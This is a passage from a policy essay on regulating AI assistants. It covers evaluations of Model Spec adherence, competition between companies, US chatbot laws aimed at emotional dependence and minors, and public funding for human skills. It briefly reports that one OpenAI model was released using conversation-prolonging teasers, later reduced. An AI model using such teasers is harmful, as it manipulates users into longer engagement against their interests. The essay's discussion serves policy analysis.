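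### Whether the models follow the rules

In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested several of OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations covering 225 points in the Model Spec. Another model scored each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and they counted a median of 6 or 7 as following the rules. GPT-4o followed the rules in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89%, and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

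GPT-5 Thinking did the scoring and also scored highest. The researchers had compared its judgments of sample replies with people's, but scores from someone outside OpenAI would be more convincing. The test also used fewer than three conversations for each point, all everyday cases in which nobody was trying to trick the model.

A test like this can measure whether an assistant flatters someone in a single reply, but not whether Joan writes less after a year, because an assistant could follow every rule in every conversation and still leave her with only an outline. OpenAI has separately added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its new models, which is more relevant here, though it concerns feelings more than skills.

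*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds significant gaps in the evidence that models follow their developers' published rules. It leaves open whether governments should regulate this. Both companies admit that their models sometimes fail to follow the rules.

Companies can correct some problems quickly, without a new law. In March 2026, OpenAI updated one of its models to use fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…", which tempt people to keep a conversation going. But OpenAI had released the model with this problem, and it alone decided how many teasers were too many.

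### Why a single restrained company may lose

OpenAI gives businesses that build on its models wide freedom to restrict their users, trusting that those who go too far "will be less competitive in an open market". Competition protects Joan from a meddling app, but it also hurts a company whose restrictions would help her later or help other people.

Suppose two companies each have 100 million users, and each user brings in $1 a month. The first company starts requiring people who are learning to write to attempt a paragraph before it will draft an essay. If 30 million users switch to the second company, the first company's monthly income falls to $70 million and the second's rises to $130 million. The users who switched write no more than before, because the second company drafts their essays. If a law requires both companies to ask for the paragraph, users gain nothing by switching, and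 each company keeps its $100 million a month.

The companies might still oppose the law. If unrestricted conversations last longer and bring in an extra 10 cents per user from advertising, each company earns $110 million without the law and $100 million with it. That would give them a reason to lobby against the law rather than agree to the same limits among themselves.

A law wouldn't reach every assistant either. In August 2025 OpenAI released two "open-weight" models, which people can download, alter and run for themselves. A determined student could use an altered copy to write his essays, though most people probably wouldn't go to the trouble.

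A company can survive being the only one to impose a restriction if its customers want it. Omar, for example, might pay for a coach that holds him to his plan. Restrictions that mainly benefit people outside the conversation are much harder to sell, so the case for a rule that binds every company is strongest for these. But lawmakers would then have to justify restricting the engineer for other people's benefit.

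### Rules for children and rules for adults

Recent American laws on chatbots overwhelmingly address emotional harms, such as dependence, delusions and self-harm. JCOTS counted nearly 100 bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July. Several of the measures JCOTS describes deal with long conversations or dependence.

| Measure | Status in August 2026 | Users it covers | What it requires |
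|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Law, passed in 2025 | Minors, for the break reminders | Companion chatbots must remind them to take a break every three hours |
| KIDS Act (federal) | Passed the House, not yet law | Minors | Chatbots must remind them to take a break after three hours |
| SB 796 (Virginia) | Bill under study | All | Notices every 30 minutes that the chatbot isn't human, and steps to detect and reduce emotional dependence |
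| JCOTS's recommendations | Advice to legislators | All | Break reminders every two hours, a summary of use after each session, and follow-on questions only for people who turn them on |

Many of the new rules single out children, partly for political reasons. A White House executive order discouraged states from passing burdensome AI laws but exempted child safety laws, and JCOTS found that several states focused on minors as a result. JCOTS also found evidence of harm among both adults and children.

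There are also good reasons to treat children differently, since they have less control over their impulses and have not yet had the chance to develop the abilities they will need as adults. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. But to apply special rules, a company has to know which users are children, and checking ages can mean collecting personal data from everyone.

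None of the rules in the table concerns whether a chatbot does a child's homework. That is a serious omission if the worst losses come from skills that people never learn.

Break reminders suit someone who talks to an AI companion all evening, but neither they nor time limits address help that takes a minute or two. People may also stop reading the reminders. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could teach them to approve everything automatically.

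Turning off follow-on questions by default seems more promising, because it changes what the assistant does without requiring anyone to read a notice. A rule requiring this would also apply to competing companies at the same time. But some of those questions are useful. JCOTS points out that they can help people learn how to use a chatbot or look for information they wouldn't otherwise have found.

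JCOTS acknowledges little evidence connecting particular design features to harm across the population. It recommends legislation anyway, because some users have suffered extreme harm and because social media companies' voluntary commitments have largely failed. This argument is strong for rules about suicide, because people could die while lawmakers wait for better evidence, but weaker for rules about skills or unfinished books, where a mistaken rule could easily do more harm than the problem it was meant to solve.

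### Slow laws and fixed ideas of a good life

American states began passing laws specifically about social media only within the past three years, and by August 2026 there was still no federal one. OpenAI announced four revisions of its Model Spec in the year to August 2026. A company can therefore change its rules much faster than a legislature can, which helps it correct bad ones but also lets it drop good ones quickly and without a vote.

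A weak law can also spread before anyone knows whether it works. Many advocacy groups withdrew their support for California's bill after legislators changed it at the industry's request, adding exemptions for products such as smart speakers and video games. Several other states then modelled their own proposals on the bill. JCOTS suggests reviewing the data from a new law after one year, which would make mistakes easier to find. But Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee such a law.

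Legislators may also write their own idea of a good life into the rules. JCOTS recommends that the default version of a chatbot should not imitate empathy or use personal pronouns, and that people should have to create an account to get a warmer one. That obstacle could help someone who is drifting away from friends, but a housebound person who enjoys the conversation might reasonably object to the state treating it as a problem. She could still opt in, so the rule is milder than a ban, though many people would never change the default.

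Rules about how companies behave require less agreement about how people should live. People who disagree about whether Joan should write or watch films can still agree that she should be able to leave a conversation easily, and that companies should report serious harm. JCOTS recommends both kinds of rule. American courts may limit stricter rules, because the First Amendment protects people's right to hear speech as well as to speak. JCOTS thinks it is too early to know whether anyone will challenge chatbot laws on these grounds.

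### Supporting skills without restricting assistants

Governments can also protect what a society knows without changing anyone's assistant. In the earlier example with 1,000 engineers, each night that one of them spent working out a fault and writing it up saved the group three nights of work. A public body could pay engineers to do this. Paying for 1,000 nights a year would save the group 3,000, and any engineer who didn't want the extra work could still take the quick answer.

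Some people would also have an assistant invent a plausible fault and write it up to get the money. The public body would need experienced engineers to check the notes, so it would have to start before they retired. Public libraries could then keep the notes where anyone could read them, along with the council minutes that Joan needs.

Schools can protect skills in a similar way. A teacher can have children do fractions by hand in class and test them without AI. This would show the teacher who was falling behind while there was still time to help, even if assistants did the children's homework.

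Public money could also pay for better evidence. The SAFE BOTs Act, a bill before the US Congress, would order a four-year study of how chatbots affect children's mental health. A study of that length could also follow adults' skills and long projects, since a year may be too short to see whether someone finishes a book or becomes a worse engineer. But the bill would stop states from passing their own laws on the matters it covers. Companies would then have one set of rules to follow, but researchers would lose the differences between states that could help them find out which rules work.

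Lawmakers can provide public support without deciding how people spend their free time, but they have to keep funding it. If a town pays for two apprentices to learn to repair pumps by hand, it has to keep paying through years when the assistant gets every answer right, which is when the council will be most tempted to cut the money.
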